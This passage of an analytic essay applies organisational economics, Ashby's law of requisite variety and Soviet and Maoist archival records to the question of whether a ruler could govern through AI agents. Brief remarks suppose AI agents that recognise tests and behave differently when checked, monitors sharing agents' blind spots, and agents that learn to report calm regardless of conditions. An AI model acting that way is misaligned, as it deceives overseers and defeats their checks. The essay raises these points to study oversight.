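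Raising α to the sixth power is correct if each link loses a new 10 percent of whatever reaches it, but losses may not compound this way in a chain of AI agents. If every agent runs the same model and misreads the same tenth of all orders, the links below the first do no further damage, and 90 percent of orders survive instead of 53 percent. However, agents in every province would then misread the same kinds of orders, and none would get them right by accident.

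Cheap AI agents could enlarge organizations even if they followed instructions no better than human clerks. In the firm with α = 0.9, halving the wage from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best number of levels from 5.6 to 12.2 and cuts the share of the owner's intention that reaches the bottom from 62 to 31 percent. When each worker costs less, it pays to employ workers who do less of what the owner wants. A ruler with a cheap AI workforce might likewise get far more done while controlling a smaller share of it.

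### Surprise checks and the limit on size

Williamson's only explanation for why α is less than 1 was the distortion of messages. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) instead starts from the idea that people shirk when they think nobody will notice. In its model, a superior checks each subordinate with some probability. Anyone caught working only part of the week loses the pay for the missing hours, and everyone else gets full pay. The more subordinates a superior has, the less likely each is to be checked, and the less they work. This limits the size of a firm in which the owner supervises everyone personally.

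The limit disappears if the owner hires supervisors and the checks are a surprise. Suppose an owner can keep ten subordinates working 90 percent of the time, and earns more this way than by working alone. The owner then makes those ten people supervisors. Since each works 90 percent of the time, each can check nine people as often as the owner checks each supervisor. The second level therefore has 90 people, the third has 810, and the sixth has 590,490. Each worker has the same pay and the same chance of a check as the original ten, and so also works 90 percent of the time, however many levels there are above.

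Their total output equals that of 531,441 full-time workers, exactly the figure that Williamson's formula gives for six links at α = 0.9. However, Williamson's firm pays a million workers to get it. In Calvo and Wellisz's firm, a supervisor who shirks can check fewer people but does not spoil the work of those below, so output per worker stays the same at any depth. If an owner who supervises *m* workers alone earns π₁, and one person working full time brings in *y*, then a new bottom level of *M* workers adds

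$$\frac{M}{m}(\pi_1 - y)$$

to profit. This is positive whenever hiring the first workers was worthwhile, so the firm can grow forever.

Calvo and Wellisz found that the result depends on whether subordinates know when they are being watched. If they do, they work only during those hours, so every hour of work requires an hour of supervision. Ten people who each work half the week then need five weeks of supervision each week. Their superiors also need an hour of supervision for each hour they work, and so on up the chain until the supervision required exceeds the hours of the person at the top.

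Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the whole argument because it rests on "brave additional assumptions", and they think Camacho and White's *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981) refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee sets out the proof in full and reports that later economists found the same result in several more realistic versions, for example when a superior can judge supervisors only by their workers' output. The proof is valid, but its assumptions fit a state badly. It assumes that workers know exactly what their superiors want and differ only in how hard they work at it, and that supervisors report honestly.

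Jean Tirole dropped the assumption of honest reports in a 1986 paper that Mookherjee summarizes. In Tirole's model, a supervisor sometimes obtains proof that a worker's task was easy, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide it. The person at the top can prevent this by rewarding supervisors for disclosing the proof and by reducing what workers gain from hiding it, but both measures usually require money or effort. Mookherjee also describes an example by the economist Saikat Datta in which collusion does limit the size of a firm, because audits at successive levels become less likely to expose it as the firm grows.

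AI agents remove the time constraint behind Calvo and Wellisz's limit, since software can record everything an agent does and another AI system can read the record at any hour. A ruler would not need surprise checks to cover unwatched hours. But if some agents can recognize a test and behave differently during it, it matters again whether they expect a check.

The other half of their mechanism does not carry over to AI agents. Checks keep people working because they could lose pay, but an AI agent has no pay to lose, and one that misunderstands an order will misunderstand it just as badly when observed. Monitoring can therefore improve an AI workforce only if someone corrects the errors it reveals, by redoing the work or changing the agent. If a checker at each link found and repaired 90 percent of the errors, α would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and six links would keep 94 percent of the ruler's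 intention. Such repairs violate Williamson's assumption that nobody compensates for earlier losses. They also require checkers who understand the original order better than the agent that got it wrong, and a checker running the same model may not.

Bribery is less of a concern with AI agents, because they have no use for money unless someone has given them a goal that money would help them achieve. But an AI supervisor with the same mistaken aims or blind spots as the agents it checks would let the same errors through without any agreement between them.

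### Pay, effort and the size of the chain

Mirrlees (1976) also traced control loss to incentives. In *The Optimal Structure of Incentives and Authority Within an Organization*, he showed how pay schedules and the structure of an organization can follow from superiors observing performance imperfectly. On this approach α, the share of a superior's intention that subordinates carry out, is no longer fixed but depends on what the superior can see and what he pays for.

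Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined this approach with Williamson's, so that effort, wages, the span and the number of levels all come out of the model. Mookherjee describes the mechanism. A superior with *s* subordinates catches a shirker with probability 1/*s*, and a shirker who is caught gets nothing. If effort costs a subordinate *v*, the wage *w* that makes honest work worthwhile must satisfy

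$$w - v \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)w \quad\text{so}\quad w \ge s\,v$$

Doubling the span doubles the wage, because each subordinate is half as likely to be caught shirking and so needs twice as much to lose. In Qian's best hierarchy, effort and pay fall with each level down from the top. As the organization grows, both fall for the workers at the bottom and rise for the top managers.

Qian also made everyone's effort multiply along the chain, as Williamson's α does, so a lazy minister reduces the output of every official below. Later readers disagree about whether this limits size. Mookherjee concludes that it does if effort can take any value and nobody can be made to work at full effort, because the losses at each level then compound. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, report that profit in Qian's model keeps rising with size, though by less and less. One possible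 reason for the difference is that pay at the bottom falls with effort in Qian's model but not in Williamson's. Mookherjee's more basic criticism is that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the effort of the people supervised.

The wage part of Qian's model does not apply to a ruler with AI agents, which removes one cost of a wide span. A ruler who watches a thousand human officials must pay them enough that they fear dismissal, but AI agents need no such premium. The multiplication of effort may still apply, with computation in place of effort. If the agent that plans a campaign uses too little computation and plans badly, the thousand agents below it will diligently carry out the bad plan. The ruler's staff can budget computation for each agent, but they still have to know where more is needed.

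### When control decays over time

Williamson's α stays the same from year to year. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it change and concluded that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the person at the top knows too little to find and correct problems.

The simulation covers a single link between a boss and a worker, both completely honest and obedient. The boss begins with perfect information. Her orders are as good as her information, and so are her requests for new information, because someone with a false picture asks the wrong questions. Random noise garbles every message in both directions. The worker also sends some routine data and anything else he thinks relevant, which partly makes up for bad questions. The cycle repeats, with each round of orders based on the latest reports.

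In the two researchers' early versions of the model, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and control varied but never collapsed. They considered this unrealistic, citing memory experiments which suggest that people distort information more when it already fits reality poorly. They therefore raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2. Information that is 90 percent right then falls to 88 percent in one step, losing about a fiftieth of its accuracy, while information that is 20 percent right falls to 14.5 percent, losing more than a quarter. Routine reports can make up for the small losses but not the large ones, so once the boss's picture of events becomes bad enough, it keeps getting worse.

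With this change, control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten simulations of 100 decision periods. It also collapsed in the other two when they ran longer. The timing was random, and nothing in the environment had changed.

The word "inevitability" in their title is too strong for what the model shows. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write that it proves nothing and only makes their conjecture plausible. The collapse depends on an exponent they added after the model had failed to produce a collapse without it. The boss in their model also forgets everything she knew before the latest report and learns nothing from outside the chain of command, whereas real rulers have newspapers, foreign diplomats and old files, and can sometimes see for themselves.

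This objection still applies to AI agents more readily than the objections about pay, because nobody in the simulation shirks or cheats. A ruler who relies on AI agents for information will base questions on their earlier reports, and an agent that answers exactly what the ruler asked will not correct a false assumption in the question. Complete records would let someone trace where the ruler's information went wrong, which Bartlett's subjects could not do, but someone must first suspect that it is wrong.

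## Ashby's law of requisite variety applied to a ruler

An order can reach the bottom of the chain of command intact and still do no good, because a ruler may have fewer different orders to give than there are situations that need different orders. Ashby (1956) turned this problem into a theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

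### The table game

Ashby began with a game for two players. The disturber picks a row of a table, and the regulator, who has seen which row, picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

A regulator who wants *a* can get it every time by answering 1 with Y, 2 with X and 3 with Z. He could get *b* or *c* just as reliably. If he had only column X, the disturber would decide the outcome.

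In any table where no column contains the same outcome twice, the regulator can keep the outcome constant only by using a different column for each row. With three columns, each outcome can occur in at most three rows, so nine rows produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns.

Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities variety, and usually measured it in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices that it takes to single one out. Eight possibilities make 3 bits, and 1,024 make 10. In bits, division becomes subtraction, so if the disturbances have variety *V*_D and the responses *V*_R, the variety left in the outcomes is

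$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

The law of requisite variety concerns which arrangements are possible in a table of disturbances and responses, so, as Ashby pointed out, no new machine can overturn it. AI can add responses, but the inequality still holds.

One condition of the law is that different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if nobody responded to them. Often they don't, because some disturbances die out by themselves. A term *K* for this buffering lowers the minimum variety of outcomes to *V*_D − *V*_R − *K*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that a popular version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, leaves out *K* and does not hold in general. A bacterium, for example, can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet this is normally enough to find food and escape poisons.

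The responses must also depend on the disturbances. Ashby covered this in a version that uses entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(O) \ge H(D) - [H(R) - H(R|D)]$$

Here *H*(*R*|*D*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. A ruler who issues orders on a whim has a large *H*(*R*) but an equally large *H*(*R*|*D*), so the term in brackets is zero and the orders do not correct for the disturbance.

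Even a regulator with plenty of responses, all tied to the disturbances, can choose the wrong ones. The law only sets a minimum.

### A thousand districts

Suppose a state has a thousand districts, each district is in one of eight conditions every day, independently of the others, and each condition needs its own response. The disturbances have a variety of three bits per district, or 3,000 bits a day. The ruler issues fifty orders a day, each chosen from 1,024 options, for a total of 500 bits. At least 2,500 bits go uncorrected, so the ruler could fully handle at most 166 districts a day and would leave the other 834 to themselves.

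If the eight conditions formed four pairs, and both conditions in each pair led to the same outcome without any action, buffering would absorb 1,000 bits and the minimum would fall to 1,500 bits, but the districts would still be mostly outside the ruler's control.

The 500 bits measure choices, and speech can carry many more bits than that. In one of his exercises, Ashby put a general's dictation at 500 bits a minute. At that rate a ruler could dictate 300,000 bits in a ten-hour day, a hundred times what the districts need. But words correct a district only to the extent that they would have been different if its condition had been different, so the ruler would first have to learn each district's condition and think about it. The ruler would have 36 seconds for each district in that day.

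Real districts also have more than eight conditions. The general in the exercise faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of 10 million. His ten signallers together can bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of that total, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders, less than 4 percent. Better intelligence alone would not help him much, because he can dictate even less than his signallers can bring him.

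Ashby himself applied the law to Hitler. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany, he wrote, but under the law his control came to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test this claim, and that its main virtue for now was that it was exact.

### Ways round the limit

A ruler who cannot issue more orders can look for structure in the disturbances. The figure of 3,000 bits holds only if the districts vary independently. If they fall into twenty regions and all the districts in a region share the same condition, the variety is only 60 bits, and fifty orders are more than enough. Ashby thought that a regulator with fixed capacity that cannot lower its standards can succeed only by finding such constraints.

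The ruler can usually lower the standard by setting a coarser target, however. If the ruler accepts six of the eight conditions, each district can vary by log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits and still meet the target. The thousand districts together can then vary by 2,585 bits, which is more than the 2,500 that the ruler cannot correct, so the law no longer rules out success. Standard rules also reduce variety by sorting many cases into a few types, as when a tax code with eight brackets treats a million different incomes as eight kinds. Such rules work poorly for cases that differ in ways the types ignore.

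Rules are also useful when disturbances repeat. There are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign one of eight responses to each of the eight conditions, so choosing a standing rule takes 24 bits. If officials apply the rule in every district every day, they correct up to 3,000 bits of disturbance a day, or about 1.1 million a year. The ruler supplies 24 of those bits, and the officials get the rest by looking at their districts.

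Ashby called this amplifying regulation. In his example, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity, which is more than they can do by hand. If they maintain air conditioners instead, they may manage it, because each conditioner gets its information from its own room and none of it passes through the men. Ashby did not think this broke the law, since the extra regulation comes from a source other than the men. He compared an amplifier to a boy who can move heavy loads only because his father agrees to do the lifting.

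A ruler with AI agents would be in the same position as the mechanics in Ashby's example, and the agents could monitor local conditions that no official has time to monitor. The father's willingness is a separate matter. Air conditioners have no purposes of their own, so the example leaves out the main difficulty with human officials and perhaps with some AI agents.

Machines could also help with searching. Ashby imagined someone looking for one particular atom among the 10⁷³ or so in the visible universe. Checking them one at a time is hopeless, but halving the candidates every second would find it in just over four minutes. A ruler could use the same method to find the one disloyal garrison among a thousand with ten yes-or-no questions. But to answer the first question, whether it is in a given half, somebody has to know the state of five hundred garrisons.

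Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, built a theory of management on Ashby's law in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). In his terms, managers have to attenuate the variety that reaches them, for instance by hearing only of exceptions, and amplify the variety they send down, for instance by letting units settle their own problems.

Beer tried this on a national economy after Salvador Allende's government invited him to Chile in 1971 to help manage the industries it was nationalizing. Project Cybersyn linked factories to Santiago by telex, and a computer program compared their production figures with the expected ones. Figures that looked abnormal went first to the factory, and to the next level up only if the factory failed to correct the problem within a set time. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out where trucks and supplies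 were and to redirect them. The operations room intended for ministers never got beyond a prototype, and the coup of September 1973 ended the project. The strike is the best evidence that the network was useful, but it provides little evidence about the software, because the people at both ends of the telex lines did the regulating.

### What a good regulator has to know

Having enough responses does not help a regulator that cannot tell which one the situation needs. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators follows a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, and in that sense is a model of the system. They measured success by how little uncertainty remains in the outcomes. Suppose a regulator sometimes meets the same state with two responses that lead to different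 outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by using the response that leads to the more common outcome more often and the other less, so it is not the best possible regulator. The best regulator must therefore get a single outcome from each state. If several responses produce that outcome, it can drop all but one without doing worse.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" has a title stronger than its theorem. Conant and Ashby noted that a needlessly complicated regulator can do equally well without being a model. A regulator's rule can also give many states the same response, so a good regulator may contain much less information about the system than the word "model" suggests. The theorem measures success only by how little uncertainty remains about the outcome, so a regulator that brought every district to the same famine would get a perfect score,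 and someone still has to decide which constant outcome is good.

Under Ashby's law, whoever does the regulating needs the knowledge. When AI agents run a ruler's districts, the agents have to distinguish the conditions that call for different responses, and the ruler doesn't. But a ruler who wants to correct the agents is regulating them, and so has to distinguish the ways they go wrong. This takes little knowledge if a thousand agents all fail in the same few ways, but as much as running the districts would if each agent fails in its own way.

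### Local answers and common action

A single count of bits for the whole state does not show whether a thousand districts are each doing something different or all doing the same thing together. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, observed that Ashby's law does not consider how the parts of a system must act together to respond effectively, and proposed a version that does. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) proved this version in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. They measure complexity in bits at each scale, where scale is roughly the number of parts that share the same behavior. To match its environment, a system must be at least as complex as the environment at every scale. This condition, too, is necessary but not sufficient.

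They also prove a sum rule, under which the complexities at all scales add up to the total information in the parts, each measured separately. Their example is a leader with two subordinates who each have two of their own, seven people in all. Suppose each person's behavior carries 3 bits. If everyone simply follows the leader, the group has 3 bits of complexity at every scale from one to seven, which adds up to 21. If all seven act independently, it has 21 bits at the smallest scale and none above. Because the total is fixed, more discipline leaves less room for local judgment.

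Fully central and fully local control each fail at some tasks. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the examples of an education policy that the capital sets for towns with different needs, and a trade policy that each city sets for itself. If a ruler makes a thousand district offices copy one order, the response is still 3 bits, however many officials carry it out. This suits a mobilization, which needs everyone to do the same thing. The attention bottleneck hurts a ruler least in that case, because one decision is enough.

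The sum rule applies when the individual behavior of each part is fixed, but AI might change that behavior. If each office could handle 6 bits instead of 3, it could use 3 for local conditions and 3 for the common order, and the state would match its environment at both scales. The ruler would still contribute the 3 bits of the common order.

### Whether setting the goal is enough

Ashby's law limits the whole controlling system, and the ruler is only one part of it. If AI agents supply the missing 2,500 bits, the state meets the law's requirement without any change in the ruler's output. The figure of one man-power for Hitler covers only his own capacity, and the state he ruled had much more.

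The strongest case for personal rule through AI is also in Ashby's book. He separated the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, who reaches it. In the table game, a ruler can say "*b*" and leave the play to a regulator who has all three columns. The ruler doesn't need to know the rows. He supplies 1.6 bits, the information in a choice among three outcomes, and gets exactly the outcome he named. Ashby concluded that perfect regulation makes complete control possible, which would mean that a ruler needs only to know what he wants.

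The district example partly supports this. Suppose the ruler orders every district to stay in one of the four conditions he likes best. There are 70 ways to choose four conditions from eight, so the order takes about 6 bits, and if the agents carry it out, it removes 1,000 bits of variety from the outcomes. The agents or chance will determine the other 2,000 bits. The ruler loses nothing by this if he doesn't care which of the four conditions each district ends up in. If he does care, he can give each district its own target, which takes 3,000 bits, or six days of orders at 500 bits a day. He has ample time for that if targets last a year.

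Nobody has a list of a real district's conditions. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to institutions and nations arguably "more art than science", and the objection is fair here, since the example simply assumed eight conditions. The real list has no obvious end, and a target covers only the items someone thought to include, which is how Soviet factories could meet their few targets at the expense of everything else. An AI agent that understood what the ruler meant might fill such gaps well, but then its understanding, rather than the ruler's order, would determine most of the outcome.

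Ashby also assumed that the regulator would obey the controller. The law doesn't cover whether it will, and his diagrams have no arrow from the outcome back to the controller that would let the controller check.

Success would make the agents' work harder to check. In Ashby's account, a good regulator blocks information about disturbances as well as the disturbances themselves. Passengers on a plane with an excellent autopilot cannot tell whether the air outside is rough. Similarly, a ruler whose AI agents reported calm in every district could not tell whether they had dealt with serious trouble, had met none, or had learned to report calm regardless. To find out, he would have to look into what happened in the districts, and spending three minutes on each of a thousand districts would take fifty hours.

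## Archive records of Stalin's and Mao's decision load

Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong left records of what one ruler of a very large state actually handled, unlike the hypothetical ruler of a thousand districts with eight conditions each. Stalin dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, and Mao led China from 1949 until his death in 1976. Both could dismiss, imprison or kill almost any subordinate, so if fear alone could free a ruler from the attention bottleneck, it should have freed them.

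Since the Russian archives opened in the early 1990s, historians have been able to count Stalin's meetings and many of the decisions he took part in. The evidence on Mao is thinner and consists largely of his instructions to colleagues and later accounts of what reached him.

### Decisions in the Politburo's name

The Politburo, a committee of about ten party leaders, stood above every other Soviet institution. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, counted its decisions year by year. He also added up the hours Stalin spent with visitors in his Kremlin office, where a register listed who came and when.

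| Year | Politburo decisions | Settled at formal sessions | Formal sessions | Stalin's office hours | Days with visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 2,251 | 1,069 | 51 | no figure | no figure |
| 1931 | 3,878 | 1,303 | 57 | 407 | 167 |
| 1934 | 3,945 | 309 | 18 | 501 | 140 |
| 1939 | 3,080 | 6 | 2 | 931 | 250 |
| 1942 | 1,211 | 0 | 0 | 1,009 | 231 |
| 1948 | 1,137 | 0 | 0 | 311 | 125 |
| 1951 | 3,214 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 47 |
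| 1952 | 1,785 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 37 |

Between 1929 and 1934 the number of Politburo decisions rose by three quarters while formal sessions fell by about two thirds. Polling replaced the sessions, with members receiving a draft and replying without meeting. They settled 628 items this way in 1929 and 3,527 in 1934, about nine in ten of that year's total. Members could object, but according to Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, they very rarely did. Historians' counts of sessions differ a little (for 1932 Rees gives 47 and Wheatcroft 43) but show the same trend.

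The formal sessions had also left little time for deliberation. Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, describes one in March 1932 with 69 participants and 171 agenda points. Even if it had lasted eight hours, each point would have had less than three minutes. Wheatcroft calls such sessions "a switching and recording mechanism". Anyone who raised a question had to bring a draft resolution, often from a state agency, so the leaders decided on text that subordinates had written. The Politburo could accept, reject or postpone the draft, or send it to a commission for rewriting.

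In 1951 Stalin was on holiday for 154 days and saw visitors on only 47 days, yet the Politburo issued 3,214 decisions, more than in 1939. His office hours work out to 18 minutes per Politburo decision in 1939 and less than two in 1951. The ratio is crude, since much of the talk in his office concerned other things and he could read drafts while he was away. But the volume of business done in his name evidently did not depend on how much time he gave it. Wheatcroft writes that Stalin increasingly relied on a few lieutenants to run matters in his absence, and was increasingly unhappy about it.

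### Who sat in Stalin's office

Wheatcroft gives two totals for the time Stalin spent with visitors between 1930 and 1953, about 10,800 hours and 10,668 hours. Both work out to about three hours for each day on which he saw anyone. Some 2,800 people appear in the register, but a few of them took up most of the time. Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the government from December 1930, was present for 8,169 hours, or roughly 77 percent of the total. The next four lieutenants were each present for between 29 and 33 percent. Judging by their combined hours, about three of the fifteen most frequent visitors were in the room at any moment, on average.

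Access to Stalin depended on the work he wanted done, not on rank. From January to November 1930 Molotov attended only 4 of the 88 meetings. In December, when he took over the government, he attended 11 of 15. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the secret police during the terror, spent 544 hours in Stalin's office in 1937, more than anyone except Molotov, although he was only a candidate member of the Politburo. Mikhail Kalinin remained a full member until he died but had little influence on decisions after 1936. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Kalinin had a share of formal authority, while Ezhov had real authority.

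The register also gives direct evidence that Stalin's attention was limited. Leading military figures accounted for about 6 percent of participation in the meetings in 1931 and 41 percent in 1944, while the share of leading members of the government fell from 46 percent in 1939 to 27 percent in 1943. Stalin had stopped taking summer holidays in 1937 and was already seeing visitors on most days, so he could make room for his generals only by seeing less of his ministers.

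Stalin's hours with visitors are a minimum for his working time, because the register covers only his Kremlin office and leaves out the papers he read alone and the telephone calls he made. It also omits the work he did on his long holidays, when he continued to see and write to colleagues. These holidays averaged 93 days a year in the 17 years when he went away for the summer. Wheatcroft calls the register a record of only a fraction of Stalin's political contacts. The register is better evidence of whom he dealt with than of how hard he worked.

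Gregory writes that Stalin spent some 1,700 hours in private meetings in 1934, more than three times Wheatcroft's figure of 501. Stalin saw visitors on 140 days that year, so 1,700 hours would mean more than twelve hours of meetings on each of those days. Gregory's figure probably counts the same hours more than once. The eight most frequent visitors in Wheatcroft's data spent a combined total of about 1,720 hours in these meetings, and that total counts a meeting four times if four of them attended.

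### Consultation and power

Nikita Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin as party leader, told a party congress in 1956 that Stalin would not tolerate collective leadership. Wheatcroft thinks this picture of a lone despot suited Stalin's surviving lieutenants because it cleared them of responsibility for what they had helped to do. In his view, Stalin governed with a working group, which Wheatcroft calls "Team-Stalin", until the end of the Second World War, and this gave way to tyranny only in Stalin's last years. He cites Boris Bazhanov, one of Stalin's early secretaries, who defected in 1928 and recalled that Stalin would let everyone else speak and then announce the conclusion most of them were already moving towards.

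Bazhanov's memories stop before Stalin had defeated his last rivals. For later years Wheatcroft depends on the register, and time spent in Stalin's office is weak evidence of influence. Molotov's 8,169 hours show that Stalin wanted him there, but not that Molotov could refuse him anything. Rees holds that Stalin consolidated a personal dictatorship as the party's central bodies declined from 1933, and Gregory describes the Politburo as largely consultative by 1936. When Stalin was away, his colleagues sent him their decisions, and in a number of cases he blocked one by refusing to approve it.

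An episode from December 1947 fits both views. Stalin wanted to cut planned investment from 60 billion rubles to 40 billion. Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed the planning commission, persuaded him to accept 50 billion, and Stalin then signed a plan for 55 billion. Stalin praised Voznesensky for disagreeing openly, and complained that the others knew Stalin couldn't know everything and "want to make me a rubber stamp". Voznesensky's colleagues later conspired against him, and the regime executed him.

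Wheatcroft is therefore probably right that Stalin consulted constantly, and his critics are right that nobody could safely outvote him. The consultation matters more for the attention bottleneck. Although everyone feared Stalin, he still spent his office hours learning from subordinates what was going on, and they decided how to present it.

### Few targets and many petitions

The leaders had very few staff of their own. Gregory reports in *The Dictator's Orders* that in January 1930 the party's Central Committee employed 375 people, fewer than 250 of whom helped to formulate, transmit and monitor policy. Gosplan, the state planning commission, had about 900, with 30 in its department for energy and electrification. The major industrial ministries had more than 10,000 each. In the small planning staff attached to the government, one person and a secretary handled all business concerning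 cars and aircraft.

The Politburo could have hired more people, but Gregory suggests that its members may have feared that a large staff would dilute their power, or may have found too few people they trusted. A ruler who trusted AI agents could avoid this shortage by using as many as he could pay for.

With so few helpers, the leaders fixed only a few numbers. Gregory finds that the two targets they set consistently were grain collections and the investment budget. Before the archives opened, Western economists had assumed that the leaders steered the economy mainly through physical targets for goods such as steel and coal. The leaders set the investment budget in rubles, and apparently nobody knew how much building the rubles bought. Ministries fought hard for their share and then spent it largely as they liked. In the margin of the draft five-year plan for 1951–55, Stalin lowered the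 growth target for industry from 80 to 70 percent and raised the one for sunflower seeds from 40–45 to 50–60 percent.

Such targets are coarse in the sense of Ashby's law, because they leave most outcomes to whoever carries them out. The Politburo tried to recover control by intervening case by case. It received thousands of petitions for more resources or an easier plan, and Gregory thinks answering them was perhaps its most burdensome task. In his best example, the Politburo had already approved the plan for distributing vehicles in the first quarter of 1933 when the party committee in Kazakhstan asked for trucks to move emergency grain. The Politburo tripled Kazakhstan's allocation, then ordered that 90 percent of cars go to the bodies that controlled farms. Those two orders made the original plan useless.

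The leaders spent time on small matters as readily as on large ones. The Politburo discussed which factory should get three cars and whether a Soviet model should follow a Buick or a Ford. Stalin's letters cover foreign policy and executions, but also whether a bridge should have one lane or two.

General rules, like the standing rule for the thousand districts, would have spared them much of this, but Soviet leaders at every level avoided such rules and overrode the few that existed. Gregory argues that a boss who hands out tractors at his discretion earns gratitude and obedience, which he would lose if tractors were allocated by a fixed rule. If Gregory is right, some rulers will refuse the easiest way to save their attention because it would take away the gratitude and obedience they want control for. They would have the same motive even if AI agents could apply a rule perfectly.

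Because Stalin could decide everything, his lieutenants were safest when they decided as little as possible, which added to his load. Gregory calls this the "dictator's curse." In August 1931 Lazar Kaganovich, who managed the party in Stalin's absence, put off a decision on grain until he had Stalin's opinion. In September 1933 Stalin protested that "the paperwork you are throwing at me is piling up to my chest" and told his colleagues to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he berated them for distributing tractors against his instructions. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it would not escalate decisions out of fear, but a developer who wanted to avoid blame could set it to escalate just as often.

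### Orders that stayed on paper

Stalin did not expect his orders to take effect by themselves. In September 1930 he proposed to Molotov a standing commission solely to check whether officials carried out the center's decisions, because he thought the decisions would otherwise "remain completely on paper". A year earlier he had worried that local branches of the secret police would not even learn of a Politburo decision on grain. Local party officials were still harassing factory managers two years after the Politburo had told them to stop, and Stalin responded by adding inspectors with overlapping duties.

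These letters show that Stalin feared evasion, but he saw saboteurs everywhere and would have suspected it whether or not it happened. The figures on secret Politburo papers don't depend on his suspicions. Recipients had to return the papers within a set time, but a 1933 survey found that only 40 percent came back. The deputy minister of heavy industry had returned five of eighteen. That 40 percent is the closest these records come to a measured value of Williamson's α, though it covers one simple order that few officials can have thought important.

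Stalin had as much trouble getting information from his ministries as getting them to obey. They resisted breaking their figures down by factory, submitted data as late and with as little detail as possible, and did not say what their building projects would cost. Stalin had chosen the heads of many of these ministries for their loyalty. Kaganovich recalled that he and Molotov got on well while both worked at party headquarters. Once Kaganovich became minister of transport and Molotov headed the government, they quarreled over rails and investment. Lieutenants took on the interests of their posts, so Stalin could not make a ministry impartial by appointing a loyal friend to run it.

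Letters from the public might have given Stalin information that bypassed his ministries. In *Letters to Stalin*, Khlevniuk reports that about 13,000 arrived between January and July 1931, and that his staff passed on roughly one in forty. A 1939 staff plan provided for 29 people to handle the letters, including fifteen full-time readers who, Khlevniuk estimates, could get through at least 200,000 a year. By 1951–52 about two letters a month reached Stalin, or one in 8,000 if the volume was still 200,000 a year.

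Stalin's staff favored letters from people who claimed to have met him, questions about Marxist theory, and proposals for inventions, including an anonymous offer of "death rays" from Egypt. Peasants wrote in great numbers, but the staff forwarded few of their letters. Khlevniuk sees no plot in this, since the staff had nothing to gain by hiding things and their choices largely matched Stalin's own interests. Their selection still left him a "partially informed leader". An AI system that learned from what a ruler opens and ignores would make the same kind of selection without any disloyalty.

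A letter that reached Stalin could have a large effect. In late 1952 a party secretary at a provincial railway station wrote that the shops lacked even rye bread. Stalin had an official sent there and discussed the food supply with senior colleagues in his office, and within a month the leadership had set up a commission on livestock farming. The commission achieved nothing while Stalin lived, mainly because he opposed any easing of taxes on the peasants, a problem that better information would not have solved.

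### Mao's rules for himself and others

Mao tried to control what the party center issued by reading all of it. On 19 May 1953 he told Liu Shaoqi, one of the party's most senior leaders, and Yang Shangkun, who ran the Central Committee's office, that documents and telegrams in the Committee's name "can be dispatched only after I have gone over them, otherwise they are invalid". The party later published the note as Mao (1953), in *Liu Shao-chi and Yang Shang-kun Criticized for Breach of Discipline*. Mao also ordered a check of everything sent out since the previous August, because he did not know how many documents he had not seen.

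Under the order, the Central Committee could issue documents no faster than Mao could read them. It let him veto finished texts but gave him no say over matters on which nobody had drafted anything. The note does not show whether his colleagues followed the order.

In the same year Mao coined some lines on which powers to keep, and he explained them in *Sixty Points On Working Methods* (Mao, 1958), a draft that he circulated to party leaders. Important powers were to stay in one hand and less important ones were to be dispersed. Party committees would make the main decisions and inspect the results, while the people carrying them out would make the smaller decisions needed to do so. Mao noted that "one hand" normally meant personal dictatorship, but said that he meant the party's committees acting collectively. The head of a committee needed to be consulted only on important matters. Mao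 did not say what made a matter important, so a subordinate could keep something from the top by considering it minor.

Much of the document is about saving leaders' attention. Mao asked for meetings with less material and a clear point of view. He advised leaders to concentrate on the most advanced and the most backward units and let the middle follow. He wanted to give up the post of head of state because this would "save a great deal of time". Senior officials were to spend four months a year away from their offices to find out for themselves what was happening. He also warned them not to depend entirely on secretaries, and wanted the person in charge to write important documents alone or jointly with others. Mao did not always write alone. *Information, Decision-Making and China's "Great Cultural Revolution"* (Schoenhals, 2006) calls the party official Hu Qiaomu Mao's "one-time ghost-writer".

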